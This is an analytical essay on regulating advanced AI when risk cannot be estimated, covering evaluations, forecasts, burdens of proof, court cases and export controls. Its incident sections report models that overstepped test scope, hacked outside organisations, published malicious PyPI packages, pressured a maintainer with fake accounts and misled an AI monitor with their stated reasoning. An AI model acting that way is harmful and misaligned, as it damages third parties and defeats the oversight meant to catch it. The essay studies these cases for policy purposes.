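A machine with a one in 100 chance of injuring one person this year has an expected harm of 0.01 injuries, and so does a machine with a one in 1,000 chance of injuring ten. The EU AI Act defines risk as a combination of the probability of harm and its severity. *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* (Paz, 2025) describes risk-based regulation as a process in which regulators identify the possible harms, estimate how likely and how severe each one is, and apply controls in proportion.

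Lift inspectors can take both numbers from accident records. No such records exist for advanced AI, so regulators have to extrapolate from other evidence, which is harder to check the further it reaches beyond present systems. Recorded incidents are the most solid evidence, but they cover only what existing systems have already done. Controlled studies also use existing systems, comparing people who have them with people who don't. Evaluations, or structured tests, can put a system into situations that have not yet arisen. Economists' mathematical models can assume any level of ability, and experts can give an opinion on anything, including human extinction.

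### Models that attacked real systems

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment. Nine days later, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. Anthropic's fuller account, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), added a fourth incident, bringing the total to seven test runs across the four incidents. In each run the model had to retrieve a hidden piece of data from a target computer. According to its instructions, it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left it connected.

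In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to PyPI, the public repository where programmers get most Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials leaked by one of them to enter a security company's database. Another model, Opus 4.7, recognised that its target was a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise because it had the same name as the fictional target. An internal research model stopped its attack when it realised that its target was real, but when researchers reran it from the same point, it usually continued the attack.

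Anthropic changed its interpretation of these runs within weeks. In July it regarded them as closer to operational failures, because the models kept describing the internet as a simulation. Researchers then replayed the Mythos 5 transcript with stronger signs that the environment was real. The model mostly continued, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Copies of Mythos 5 that saw the same outputs without the preceding context were much more likely to recognise that the system was real. Anthropic concluded that the model had reasoned its way towards continuing, and called its behaviour reckless.

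It is hard to say even how often such behaviour occurs. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts from tests in which it thought a model might have reached the internet, and found six harmful runs, or one in 23,500. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) deliberately enabled internet access in its own tests, and Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs, or about one in five. In the worst of them, according to AISI (2026), the model submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer to accept it, though no real-world harm resulted. The two rates differ almost 5,000-fold, but they come from different models and conditions, and the first search also missed an incident, so a regulator who needed one figure for likelihood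 would have no good reason to choose either.

Regulators can learn about later systems from these incidents. Anthropic had already seen biased reasoning and recklessness in mild forms, and the 2026 cases show how much damage they can do once a model is capable enough and a safeguard fails. In its four incidents, however, Anthropic found no coordination between models, no attempt to hide the evidence and no goal beyond the assigned task. The models were also following instructions to attack something, and they lacked the safeguards that come with released versions.

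The incidents also don't show that more capable models behave worse. Mythos 5.1 is more capable than Mythos 5 and did harm less often in later tests. Part of the difference comes from a decision that no outsider could have predicted. Anthropic had trained two versions of Mythos 5, one of them with exercises that reward a model for giving up when a task is impossible. It released the other version, which employees found much more usable, and now considers leaving out the exercises a mistake. How often next year's systems misbehave will depend on similar decisions that companies have not yet made. The harm will probably become more severe as capability rises, so total harm could rise or fall.

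### Trials, tests and the evaluation gap

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports a controlled trial in which 153 novices were randomly assigned to use either large language models (LLMs) or only the internet while they attempted laboratory tasks that resemble the steps of building a virus. In the LLM group, 5.2% completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6% in the internet-only group. A later analysis that pooled the tasks estimated that LLM access made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62, so it might have cut the success rate by about a quarter or more than doubled it. The trial ran in the summer of 2025, and developers had released newer models by the time the results appeared in February 2026.

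Evaluations are quicker. After the break-ins, Anthropic built simulated exercises that a model could solve only by going outside the permitted scope, and recorded how often it took a severely harmful action, such as planting malicious code or breaking into an outside system. Out of 150 runs, Mythos 5 did so in 82%, Opus 5 in 31% and Mythos 5.1 in 33%. These rates probably overstate how often this would happen in ordinary use, because the automated examiner tries to provoke bad behaviour and nobody knows how often real users set impossible tasks. In every harmful run, the model had also correctly described at least part of the situation as fake.

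Researchers disagree about how much weight such results deserve. Anthropic is cautious about applying them to the real world. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), a study from AISI, found that the model often attacked even in situations where, if asked directly, it answered that an attack would harm real people. The study found similar results in models from other companies, and it advises evaluators to treat harmful behaviour in a test as important evidence even if the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. This is the safer advice for a regulator, because Mythos 5 had also convinced itself that the real internet was a simulation.

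Researchers call the difference between a model's test results and its behaviour in use the *evaluation gap*. Part of the gap arises because models are getting better at recognising tests, but a more basic problem is that tests don't cover every situation models meet in use. Anthropic's checks before release gave no warning of the break-ins because none of them had combined a hacking exercise with mixed signs of whether it was real and no permitted solution.

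The number of tests also limits how low a failure rate they can establish. If a model passes all of *n* independent tests, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at 95% confidence. After 10,000 passed tests, that is three in 10,000, so a model that handles 100 million tasks a day could fail 30,000 times a day. This bound holds only if the tests resemble real use.

Monitoring models while they are in use could narrow the gap, but monitors can also be wrong. In the PyPI incident, one of Anthropic's AI monitors flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because the model's stated reasons led the monitor to conclude that nothing real was at stake. When researchers removed those reasons from the transcript, the monitor flagged about half of the actions.

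### Growth and jobs

The economist Daron Acemoglu used a simple model in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024) to estimate how much AI would raise American productivity over ten years:

productivity gain = share of the economy's tasks affected × average cost saving

Daron Acemoglu took about 20% of tasks as exposed to AI and 23% of those as profitable to automate, or 4.6% of all tasks. Studies of existing tools suggested labour savings of 27%, or about 14.4% of total costs once other inputs are counted. Multiplying 4.6% by 14.4% gives a productivity gain of 0.66% over a decade. *AI and Growth* (2024), by Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel, applies the same formula to other studies. Its median estimate is 0.68 percentage points a year, about ten times as much, within a range of 0.07 to 1.24.

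So two careful teams using the same theory to assess the same technology reached estimates that differed tenfold because they chose different inputs. For advanced AI, all the inputs are unknown. The formula is also an approximation that works only for small changes, so it is unreliable for the large transformation that legislators most want to understand.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* reports forecasts from 69 leading economists surveyed between October 2025 and February 2026. They gave a 14% chance of rapid progress by 2030, meaning AI that outperforms all humans at many tasks and can run a business as well as a competent chief executive. Assuming rapid progress, the median economist forecast annual growth of 3.5% in 2050, compared with 2.5% without that assumption. In the rapid-progress case, the share of adults working or looking for work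 would fall from 62.6% to 55%. About half of that decline, some ten million jobs, would be due to AI.

The economists gave reasons why machines that can replace executives might add only a percentage point to growth, including shortages of energy and chips, an ageing population and the decades that earlier technologies took to raise productivity. They were also very unsure, and their 80% interval for growth in the rapid case ran from 1% to 7%. After twenty years, an economy growing at 1% a year is 22% larger, and one growing at 7% is almost four times as large. A finance ministry planning pensions or retraining would need different policies for these two outcomes.

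Todd found that most groups had underestimated recent gains in AI's abilities, which is a reason to think that 14% is too low. His finding is little help in judging the growth forecasts, because nobody has yet been able to check the accuracy of forecasts about how very capable AI would affect an economy.

### Normal technology or rapid upheaval

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made the best-known case for gradual change in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They compare AI with electricity, so by "normal" they do not mean unimportant. They distinguish progress in AI methods from the development of useful products and from adoption by people and organisations. Adoption can only go as fast as organisations change. Factories needed around forty years to get the full benefit of electric motors, because owners first had to redesign buildings and working practices around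 them. Fields such as medicine adopt new methods slowly because mistakes can kill people. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore expect change to take decades, with people increasingly employed to direct and check AI.

The *AI 2027* scenario rejects the assumption that adoption sets the pace. An AI company can use a new model for research the day it finishes training it, without waiting for hospitals or factories to adopt it. Naam's finding that AI lagged far behind the forecasts even inside OpenAI supports Narayanan and Kapoor. However, METR's estimate that the pace doubled at Anthropic supports *AI 2027*.

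Slow adoption protects society from some harms better than others. It would spread job losses over years and give schools, courts and tax systems time to adjust. But it offers little protection against attacks. The model that uploaded malicious software to PyPI did so without any business having to reorganise around it. Narayanan and Kapoor would reply that defenders have AI as well, and that policy should make society more resilient instead of trying to limit who has the technology. Their advice is good if people can repair the damage that attacks cause, but nobody knows whether they will still be able to when AI systems are more capable.

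*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) analysed forecasts by 339 experts. Roughly half of the variation came from differences between experts, and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty. More polling will therefore not settle everything, because much doubt would remain even if the experts agreed with one another.

### Extinction and longer lives

Disagreement is widest about the worst outcomes. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, the median superforecaster gave a 0.38% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median AI specialist gave 3%. Comparing forecasting records does not settle the disagreement. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that superforecasters and specialists were about equally accurate on 38 questions with answers by mid-2025.

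The Forecasting Research Institute's *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* describes a project that brought together 22 people who disagreed sharply about the risk of AI causing an existential catastrophe, meaning extinction or something close to it. The concerned group put the chance of this happening by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics at 0.12%. They debated at length and neither side moved much. They also looked for events before 2030 that would change their minds, but one of the best they found would be expected to narrow the 20-point gap by only about one percentage point. Legislators who postpone a decision until the experts agree may therefore wait a long time. The two groups were much closer on whether AI would severely damage humanity within the next thousand years, which the sceptics put at 30% and the concerned group at 40%.

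Experts and superforecasters disagree less about smaller disasters than about extinction. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, based on a survey in May and June 2026, asked about the chance of an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage by 2050. Experts gave a 62% chance, superforecasters 70%, and the public 35%. Superforecasters were slightly more worried than experts here, although in 2022 they had been far less worried than specialists about extinction. Fifty deaths is also close to the threshold for catastrophe in California's SB 53, so both groups think a disaster of about that size is more likely than not.

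AI's possible benefits are as uncertain as its harms, and forecasters have given them less attention. Amodei, whose company would profit from the technology, predicted in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) that AI could compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into five to ten. He called such predictions guesses. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, forecasters expected that with rapid progress, American life expectancy would rise by almost 16 years by 2100 and deaths from certain diseases would fall by about 80%.

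| Forecast | Slow AI progress | Rapid AI progress |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of an AI catastrophe that kills over 10% of people, by 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| The same, by 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| The same, by 2100 | 2% | 10% |
| Cybercrime losses reported to the FBI in 2031 | $46 billion | $70 billion |
| Rise in US life expectancy by 2100 | 6 years | almost 16 years |

In the table, the futures in which a law that slows AI down would prevent more harm are also those in which it would cause more deaths by delaying cures. The evidence about these cures is incomplete too. We can't tell from a model's score on biology questions how many drug candidates will succeed in human trials, or who will be able to afford the ones that do. And while the victims of an accident appear in the news, no one can name the patients who would have been saved if a cure had not arrived ten years late.

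### What happens to the sums

Risk-based laws need estimates of good and harm at several points. The EU's AI Act sorts uses of AI into tiers, from banned to almost unregulated. Its drafters could draw on experience with existing software to decide which tier the screening of job applicants belonged in, but they have no such experience with a system that can do most jobs. Proportionality, the principle in European law that a measure must not go further than its aim requires, is similarly hard to apply, because nobody can judge whether a burden is excessive without some idea of how large the danger is.

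Cost-benefit analysis, which American presidents have required of agencies since 1981, breaks down because even the lower estimate of extinction risk would justify almost any cost. Suppose a rule would cut that risk by a tenth. With eight billion people alive, it would save about three million lives on average if the superforecasters' estimate of 0.38% is right, and 24 million if the specialists' 3% is right. At $10 million a life, which is lower than the figure American agencies commonly use, saving three million lives is worth $30 trillion, so the eightfold disagreement about likelihood hardly affects the decision.

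The result depends instead on the assumed reduction of a tenth, for which there is no evidence. If the rule drove development towards less careful companies, it would do harm. An opponent could make an equally crude calculation with the health forecasts. If the rule turned rapid progress into slow progress, it would take about ten years off life expectancy. Across 340 million Americans, that is 3.4 billion years of life lost, more than the rule would save on either estimate of extinction risk, counting each life saved as forty years. An agency could use these methods to defend whichever conclusion it had already reached.

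### "Systemic risk" in the AI Act

The AI Act's heaviest duties for general-purpose models depend on the term "systemic risk", which comes from finance, where it means that one bank's failure could bring down others. *Regulating Uncertainty* (Carey, 2025) argues that in the Act the term is a placeholder for uncertainty about what the models will do. Regulators could study the cascade of failures in 2008 in detail, but the risks of general-purpose models also include damage to democracy and fundamental rights, which is diffuse, speculative and hard to measure.

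The Act's wording supports this. A model poses systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that any model above its compute threshold has them, and nobody has to identify a danger first. This definition barely describes risk, but it is more defensible as a way of deciding who has to investigate, because unknown dangers are more likely to appear first in the most capable models.

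Carey's complaint that the Act abandons proportionality is also partly right. The Act sorts uses of AI into several tiers, but it classes models only by whether they pose systemic risk, so a model just above the threshold is in the same class as one trained with a hundred times as much compute. The duties leave more room for judgement, because a provider has to assess and mitigate the risks of its particular model.

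That flexibility leads to Carey's most serious charge, that the Act leaves private companies to decide what counts as systemic risk. The Commission's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, limits their freedom. Companies that sign it must always examine four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. They must also look for others. But each company sets its own criteria for acceptable risk and judges whether its model meets them.

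Companies make the first decision, but the Commission can overrule them. Since August 2026 it has had the power to demand changes to a model, restrict it or have it withdrawn from the market. Its ability to use this power well depends on what it knows. To reject a company's risk criterion, officials would have to show that a different level of risk is the right one, using the same incidents, tests and forecasts as the company, except any it hadn't shared. It makes sense for the developer to do the first assessment, since it knows its model best. But METR found the evidence in one of Anthropic's risk reports inadequate, and an official without METR's access would have been less likely to notice the problem.

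### Preparing for harm that nobody can predict

Howell (2024) argues in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence in a World of Uncertainty* that rules based on risk management cannot prevent truly unexpected harm. Risk management requires knowing the possible outcomes, and Howell thinks nobody can know them for modern AI because the systems and the settings in which they are used are too complex. Howell regards some harm as inevitable while society learns, and prefers rules for specific uses, combined with redress and insurance for people who are harmed.

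Howell is right that nobody can manage a risk that nobody has thought of. But many of the feared outcomes have already been identified, and only their odds are unknown. Anyone could have imagined a hacking model attacking outsiders after a test environment was accidentally left open. Anthropic believes that the 2026 incidents would not have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended, and isolating them required no estimate of probability. Redress works only if the victims survive and someone can afford to pay them.

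The legal scholar Noam Kolt starts from a similar premise in *Algorithmic Black Swans* (2024) and reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. A black swan is an extreme event that is hard to predict and seems obvious afterwards, such as the financial crisis of 2008. Kolt proposes preparing for such events, using public health, finance and climate policy as models. A hospital, for example, can keep spare beds without knowing which virus will cause the next outbreak. Kolt similarly wants regulators to try several measures with different weaknesses, choose ones they can expand quickly, and keep experimenting. Kolt would also give worst cases more weight in cost-benefit analysis, arguing that people, including lawmakers, habitually overlook them.

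Kolt's advice answers Howell's point about rare and irreparable harm, but it needs a limit, because one can always imagine a worse case. One such case is a government that overreaches with emergency powers over AI. The advice is easier to follow for spare capacity, which is useful in many emergencies, than for a ban justified by only one.

*Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen, 2025) explains why extreme harm may be more common than the usual formula suggests. A complex system has many parts that affect one another, so no one can work out its behaviour by studying the parts separately. For instance, a power cut can disable the internet, and losing the internet can cause more power cuts. AI adds to the risk because thousands of products may depend on one underlying model and share its defects.

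Suppose a hundred hospitals each use a different AI system, and each system has a 1% chance of failing on a given day. On average, one hospital a day has a failure, and the others can take its patients. If all hundred instead use the same system, which has a 1% chance each day of failing everywhere at once, the average is still one hospital failure a day. Multiplying likelihood by severity gives the same result in both cases, but only the second can leave a country without working hospitals.

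Cascades also make severity hard to estimate. If each failure causes *R* further failures on average, and *R* is below one, a single failure leads to an average of 1/(1 − *R*) failures in total. The total is 10 when *R* is 0.9 and 20 when it is 0.95, so a small error in measuring the connections can double the estimated damage. When *R* is one or more, only the size of the network limits the damage. For this reason, Kolt and colleagues object to the AI Act's reference to "reasonably foreseeable" effects, which largely leaves out harm that spreads unpredictably from one system to another.

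Paz goes further and argues that better risk estimates cannot fix risk-based regulation, because companies adapt to the rules. They redesign products to fit a lighter category or pass the danger on to their customers, and the harm then occurs where nobody measures it. The history of compute and cost thresholds suggests that companies do adapt in this way. But Paz's paper makes a conceptual argument and doesn't measure any case. Its argument would also imply that risk-based regulation cannot work for nuclear power, whose risks regulators have controlled fairly well.

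Kolt and colleagues draw a more useful lesson from complexity theory, which is that the case for intervention can weaken as evidence accumulates. A lockdown, for example, does much more good before a disease has spread than after. This supports acting early against AI failures that could spread quickly. But health officials who close a border usually know how a virus travels, whereas nobody yet knows which connections between AI systems would carry a serious failure, so a regulator who acts early might cut the wrong ones.

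## How law treats harm that has not yet happened

A regulator that acts to prevent a harm that has not yet happened will probably be challenged in court by a company that calls the danger speculative. When neither side can prove much, the outcome depends on two rules. The *burden of proof* determines which side must produce the evidence, and so which side loses if there isn't enough. The *standard of proof* is how convincing that evidence must be. In most civil cases a claimant must show only that the claim is more likely true than not, while a criminal prosecutor must prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt.

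The higher the standard of proof, the more it matters which side has the burden of meeting it. Suppose an official thinks there is a 30% chance that an AI system is dangerous. If the standard is "more likely than not", the system can go on sale whichever side has the burden, because the regulator cannot show that it is dangerous and the developer can show that it is safe. If the standard is 90% certainty, neither side can meet it, so the side with the burden loses. At a standard of *s*, the burden decides the outcome whenever the estimated chance of danger is between 1 − *s* and *s*. At 50% that happens only in an exact tie, but at 90% it happens for any estimate between 10% and 90%.

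For forty years, under the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had to show that a chemical might present an unreasonable risk before it could order tests, although it often needed the tests to show that. In roughly three decades, the EPA ordered tests on about 200 of the 62,000 or so chemicals that were already on the market when the law passed, and restricted five. It spent ten years on a ban on asbestos, but in 1991 a federal appeals court overturned most of the ban because the agency had not properly considered milder measures. In 2006 the European Union put the burden of proof on manufacturers by requiring them to submit safety data before they could sell a chemical. A law that let officials test an advanced AI system only after showing that it was dangerous would create the same problem as the 1976 act.

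### An imagined rule in a European court

Suppose a regulator bars companies from letting an AI system do AI research without human supervision until the regulator has approved the system. The regulator fears that such a system could escape its developer's control. It can cite the break-ins of 2026, tests in which models behaved recklessly, surveys in which experts disagree widely, and METR's estimate that AI has sped up research at Anthropic. No system of this kind has caused a disaster, and a developer sues.

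A European court would start from the *precautionary principle*, a family of rules that allow or require protection before anyone has scientifically proved a danger. The EU's treaties name it as a basis of environmental policy, and EU courts also apply it to health. In a Communication of February 2000, the European Commission said it would rely on the principle only when officials had identified potentially dangerous effects and a scientific evaluation could not determine the size of the risk with enough certainty. Their response should be proportionate, non-discriminatory and consistent with earlier measures. They should weigh the costs and benefits of acting and of not acting, review the measure as evidence comes in, and make someone responsible for producing the missing evidence. The Commission observed that approval schemes for medicines and pesticides already place this responsibility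 on the producer, but declined to make this a general rule.

The leading case is *Pfizer Animal Health* (T-13/99), which the EU's Court of First Instance decided in 2002. Farmers fed virginiamycin, an antibiotic that only Pfizer made, to healthy animals to make them grow faster. The EU's member states banned this use because they feared that resistant bacteria would pass from animals to people, even though the EU's scientific committee had found no immediate risk to public health. The court upheld the ban. It held that governments did not have to wait until the danger was fully apparent, and that they could reject their advisers' conclusion if they gave reasons of comparable scientific quality. But it also held that they could not act on a "purely hypothetical" risk based on conjecture.

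The imagined rule would have a fair chance under *Pfizer*. The regulator can point to models that broke into real systems, much as the member states could point to resistant bacteria in animals. The dispute in *Pfizer* was whether resistance would spread from farms to hospitals, and here it would be whether reckless hacking could lead to an escape from human control. The developer's best argument would be that this step is much larger for AI, because the systems the rule covers do not exist and nobody can examine them. The regulator's case would be very weak if it relied only on surveys and thought experiments. It would also be stronger for a permit scheme with mandatory annual review than for a permanent ban, which a court could more easily find disproportionate.

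### The same rule in an American court

American judges first ask what Congress has authorised. If Congress created an AI agency and told it to adopt standards "reasonably necessary or appropriate" for public safety, that wording would be close to the workplace safety law behind the *Benzene* case of 1980. In 1978 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration cut the limit on benzene, a cause of leukaemia, from ten parts per million of workplace air to one. It had little data on deaths at ten parts and assumed that no level was safe. The Supreme Court struck down the new limit. In the leading opinion, four justices held that the agency had to show that workers more likely than not faced a significant risk under the old limit.

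That test is easier to meet than it sounds, because an agency must show that a significant risk more likely than not exists, not that the harm itself is more likely than not. The justices suggested that a reasonable person might well consider a one in 1,000 chance of death significant, and they let agencies make cautious assumptions that reputable scientists support. Superforecasters' estimate of a 0.38% chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 is almost four times that figure, and specialists' estimate of 3% is thirty times. But the AI agency could easily lose on today's record, because it would have to persuade a court that such opinions count as evidence and that they apply to unsupervised AI research rather than to AI in general.

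Losing would also cause delay. The workplace agency collected better evidence and adopted the same benzene limit again in 1987. Nicholson and Landrigan estimated in 1989 that workers' exposure above that limit during the delay would eventually cause between 30 and 490 extra deaths from leukaemia.

*Baltimore Gas* (1983) would help the AI agency defend its forecast in court. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission had told its licensing boards to assume that permanently buried nuclear waste would release no radioactivity. The Supreme Court accepted this assumption and wrote that judges should be at their most deferential when an agency makes predictions within its expertise "at the frontiers of science". A court that took this approach would hesitate to replace the AI agency's forecast with its own. But the precedent can also protect an agency that assumes a risk is absent, as the Commission did.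 An AI agency under a different president could cite the case to defend a conclusion that unsupervised research was harmless.

Two newer doctrines limit how broadly an agency can interpret its powers. Under the first, the *major questions doctrine*, an agency needs clear authorisation from Congress for a decision of vast economic and political significance. The Supreme Court applied it to power-station emissions in *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022). Control over how the leading AI companies do research would surely qualify, since they are spending hundreds of billions of dollars on it. Words like "reasonably necessary" would probably not be clear enough authorisation, so the imagined rule would fail even if the agency's evidence were excellent. The rule would probably survive this objection if Congress had passed a statute expressly requiring approval for automated AI research.

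In *Loper Bright* (2024), the US Supreme Court ended forty years of deference to agencies' readings of ambiguous statutes. If Congress used terms such as "AI research" or "supervision" in a statute, judges would therefore decide for themselves what they mean. The decision left deference on facts largely alone, so *Baltimore Gas* still matters. It also allows Congress to expressly authorize an agency to define a term. Legislators who expect AI to change quickly have a strong reason to include that authority in the statute, because otherwise each new technique could lead to a lawsuit over whether an existing term covers it.

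### The export controls of June 2026

The US government has already restricted two AI models without a statute written for the purpose. On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that called for a voluntary framework for reviewing frontier models and disclaimed any licensing requirement. Ten days later Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic that it needed an export licence before any foreign national, including its own employees, could use its new Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. Anthropic had about 90 minutes to comply, according to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). It could not sort its users by nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

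*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) describes how the two sides disagreed about basic facts. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said that a method of getting around Fable's safeguards amounted to making a cyberweapon usable. Anthropic replied that a tester had found a narrow method that exposed a few minor vulnerabilities, which other public models could also find. Outsiders had no way to judge between these accounts because the government had published neither its order nor its reasons, as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* noted. The official in charge of export controls later told Congress that no other agency had reviewed the decision and that the law did not require such a review (S&P Global, 2026).

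The legal basis was also new. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two grounds in the letter: a power to impose interim controls on emerging technology, and a power to stop goods from reaching the military intelligence services of certain countries. Neither power had ever supported a worldwide restriction on every foreign person. Commerce also had to treat answering a user's question over the internet as an export, although it had stated in three published advisory opinions that remote use of software is not one. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers this a considerable stretch, because a user never receives the model's weights or code. Commerce would probably answer that foreign companies can copy a model's abilities by distillation.

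After *Loper Bright*, a judge would owe Commerce no deference on what "export" means, and the major questions doctrine would make its position harder to defend. But Congress has exempted export-control decisions from the statute people normally use to challenge an agency's reasoning, so a challenger must argue that Commerce exceeded its legal powers or violated the Constitution, not just that its evidence was poor. An Anthropic customer sued on 23 June. *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (2026) reports that Lutnick withdrew the controls one week later, after Anthropic had agreed to additional safeguards.

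This approach suited a sudden danger because its lead time was a few hours, compared with years for the EU's AI Act. But the government never had to state what it was trying to prove, so developers could not learn from the episode which models were safe to release. OpenAI soon limited the first release of its GPT-5.6 model to a small group of partners at the government's request, and released it widely only after officials agreed. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* concludes that the framework is voluntary in name only. The administration finished the framework in August but kept it secret, so American developers now carry a burden of proof without knowing what standard they must meet. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner 2026) lists which models the framework covers among the details still unknown in October.

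It is doubtful that the system would last if a company refused to cooperate. Just Security expects the courts to block any mandatory permit scheme that lacks a plausible basis in statute. The companies have little reason to test this in court, because a lawsuit would take months, while a single letter stopped two leading models in an evening.

### How much evidence to demand

Legislators can pass a statute without meeting an agency's burden of proof, but they argue about evidence in similar terms. California's SB 1047 would have barred developers from releasing a covered model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He agreed that the state could not wait for a catastrophe, but he refused to accept a solution "not informed by an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities". He asked a group of experts for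 advice, and a year after the veto he signed SB 53, which mainly requires companies to publish information and file reports.

The experts had defined "evidence" more broadly than many of the bill's opponents did. In their June 2025 report, they included predictions from sound technical methods as well as harms already observed. They argued that nobody needs to watch a nuclear weapon explode to know that it would do great damage. Physicists can predict that damage because they understand the mechanism, but there is no equivalent theory for predicting what an advanced AI system will do.

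*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) warns that a high standard of proof leads governments to neglect risks that are new or hard to measure. Such a standard also suits companies that want to delay regulation. Studies had linked smoking to lung cancer by 1950, but the United States did not require warnings on cigarette packets until 1966, and in the meantime the tobacco industry called for more research. Oil companies used similar arguments about the climate in the 1980s, when Exxon's own scientists were already forecasting global warming with some accuracy. Casper and colleagues list 15 policies that would help governments find evidence, and argue that these should come first. They do not conclude that governments should act without evidence.

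The tobacco companies' history is a good reason to distrust a company that asks for more proof while it controls the data, but a weaker reason to believe the warnings about advanced AI. The tobacco companies were disputing evidence that existed, since doctors could count the smokers who had died. Much of the evidence about systems that nobody has built does not exist, and a company that asks for it may be sincere.

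Bommasani and colleagues (2025), writing in *Science*, reach a similar position from the opposite starting point. They want evidence to guide AI policy, so they call for laws that produce it through testing before release, monitoring afterwards, and legal protection for outside researchers who examine models in good faith. Similarly, the Senate's testing bill, S. 2938, as published on congress.wiki, would have officials test advanced systems first and then use the results to recommend standards and possibly licensing. This approach avoids the trap in the old chemicals law, because a regulator can order a test without first proving danger. It works only if the results arrive before the harm, a weakness Bengio and colleagues describe in their account of the evidence dilemma.

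The best argument for requiring evidence before regulating is about government power more than cost. Narayanan and Kapoor argued in *AI Existential Risk Probabilities Are Too Unreliable to Inform Policy* (2024) that a liberal state should not restrict people's freedom based on beliefs that reasonable people can reject, and that estimates of extinction risk are such beliefs. A government that can act on fear alone can choose which companies to target. The June controls applied to one company, which was already in a legal fight with the Pentagon, and reportedly not to rivals whose models had similar hacking abilities. The government may have had good reasons, but because it did not have to prove anything, outsiders could not tell whether the decision was sound or vindictive.

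Precaution can also cause deaths. After the Fukushima accident of 2011, Germany began closing its nuclear power stations early and burned more coal instead. The economists Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha estimated that the resulting air pollution caused about 1,100 extra deaths a year. A requirement to show that a danger is real, and that a rule would reduce it, protects people from mistakes of this kind. It also gives a legislature something to measure later, so that supporters of a useless rule can't simply credit it with preventing a disaster that did not happen.

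These points are persuasive against bans and secret orders. They are much weaker against a duty to run tests, which restricts freedom far less and produces the evidence that sceptics want. They also depend on a society being able to survive a mistake long enough to gather proof, which is true of most products but may not be of a system that escapes human control.

In September 2026, a coalition of advocacy groups wrote to US senators that the summer's incidents had made "substantial catastrophic and plausibly existential risks" clear, and asked for binding standards and compulsory independent audits (ARI, 2026). The incidents are good evidence that such audits are needed, since the companies' own checks had failed. They are much weaker evidence of extinction risk, because Anthropic found no model among its four cases that pursued a goal beyond its assigned task.

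### Moving the burden to the developer

Under an approval system, a product stays off the market until its maker has shown that it is safe enough. American medicines law changed in this direction after 1937, when a liquid medicine called Elixir Sulfanilamide killed more than 100 people. Its maker had not tested it for safety, and the law did not require a test. Officials could seize the remaining bottles only because the word "elixir" implied that the product contained alcohol, which it did not. From 1938 a company had to submit evidence of safety before selling a new drug, but it could go ahead if the Food and Drug Administration did not object within a set time. The burden of proof has stayed on the company, but since 1962 it has also needed the agency's approval, so a new drug stays off the market if the agency does not act.

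The choice of standard matters even more for advanced AI. If a developer had to show, with 95% confidence, that its model would seriously misbehave in fewer than one in a million tasks, the model would have to pass about three million tests that resembled real use and that it did not recognise as tests. Perhaps no developer could manage that, in which case the approval system would amount to a ban that legislators had not voted for. If the developer had to show only that it had followed good practice, almost every model would pass. Legislators who support "approval before release" without naming a standard therefore leave the most important decision to someone else.

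### Three federal bills

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three proposals that were before the US Congress in December 2026. They divide the burden differently, but each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system of evaluations, and let the government block dangerous models. None had become law.

| Bill | Who tests the model | Who has to prove what | If the evidence is inconclusive |
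|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Rep. Trahan) | Independent organisations | The government must justify an order to stop a model | The model stays in use |
| MONITOR Act (Sen. Schiff) | Independent organisations | The developer must win approval before release | The model stays unreleased |
| SAFE AI Act (Reps. Beyer, Jacobs and Maloy) | Government evaluators inside the companies | The developer must meet federal safety standards; the Commerce Secretary can block a model that seems unacceptably dangerous | Depends on how the regulator writes the standards |

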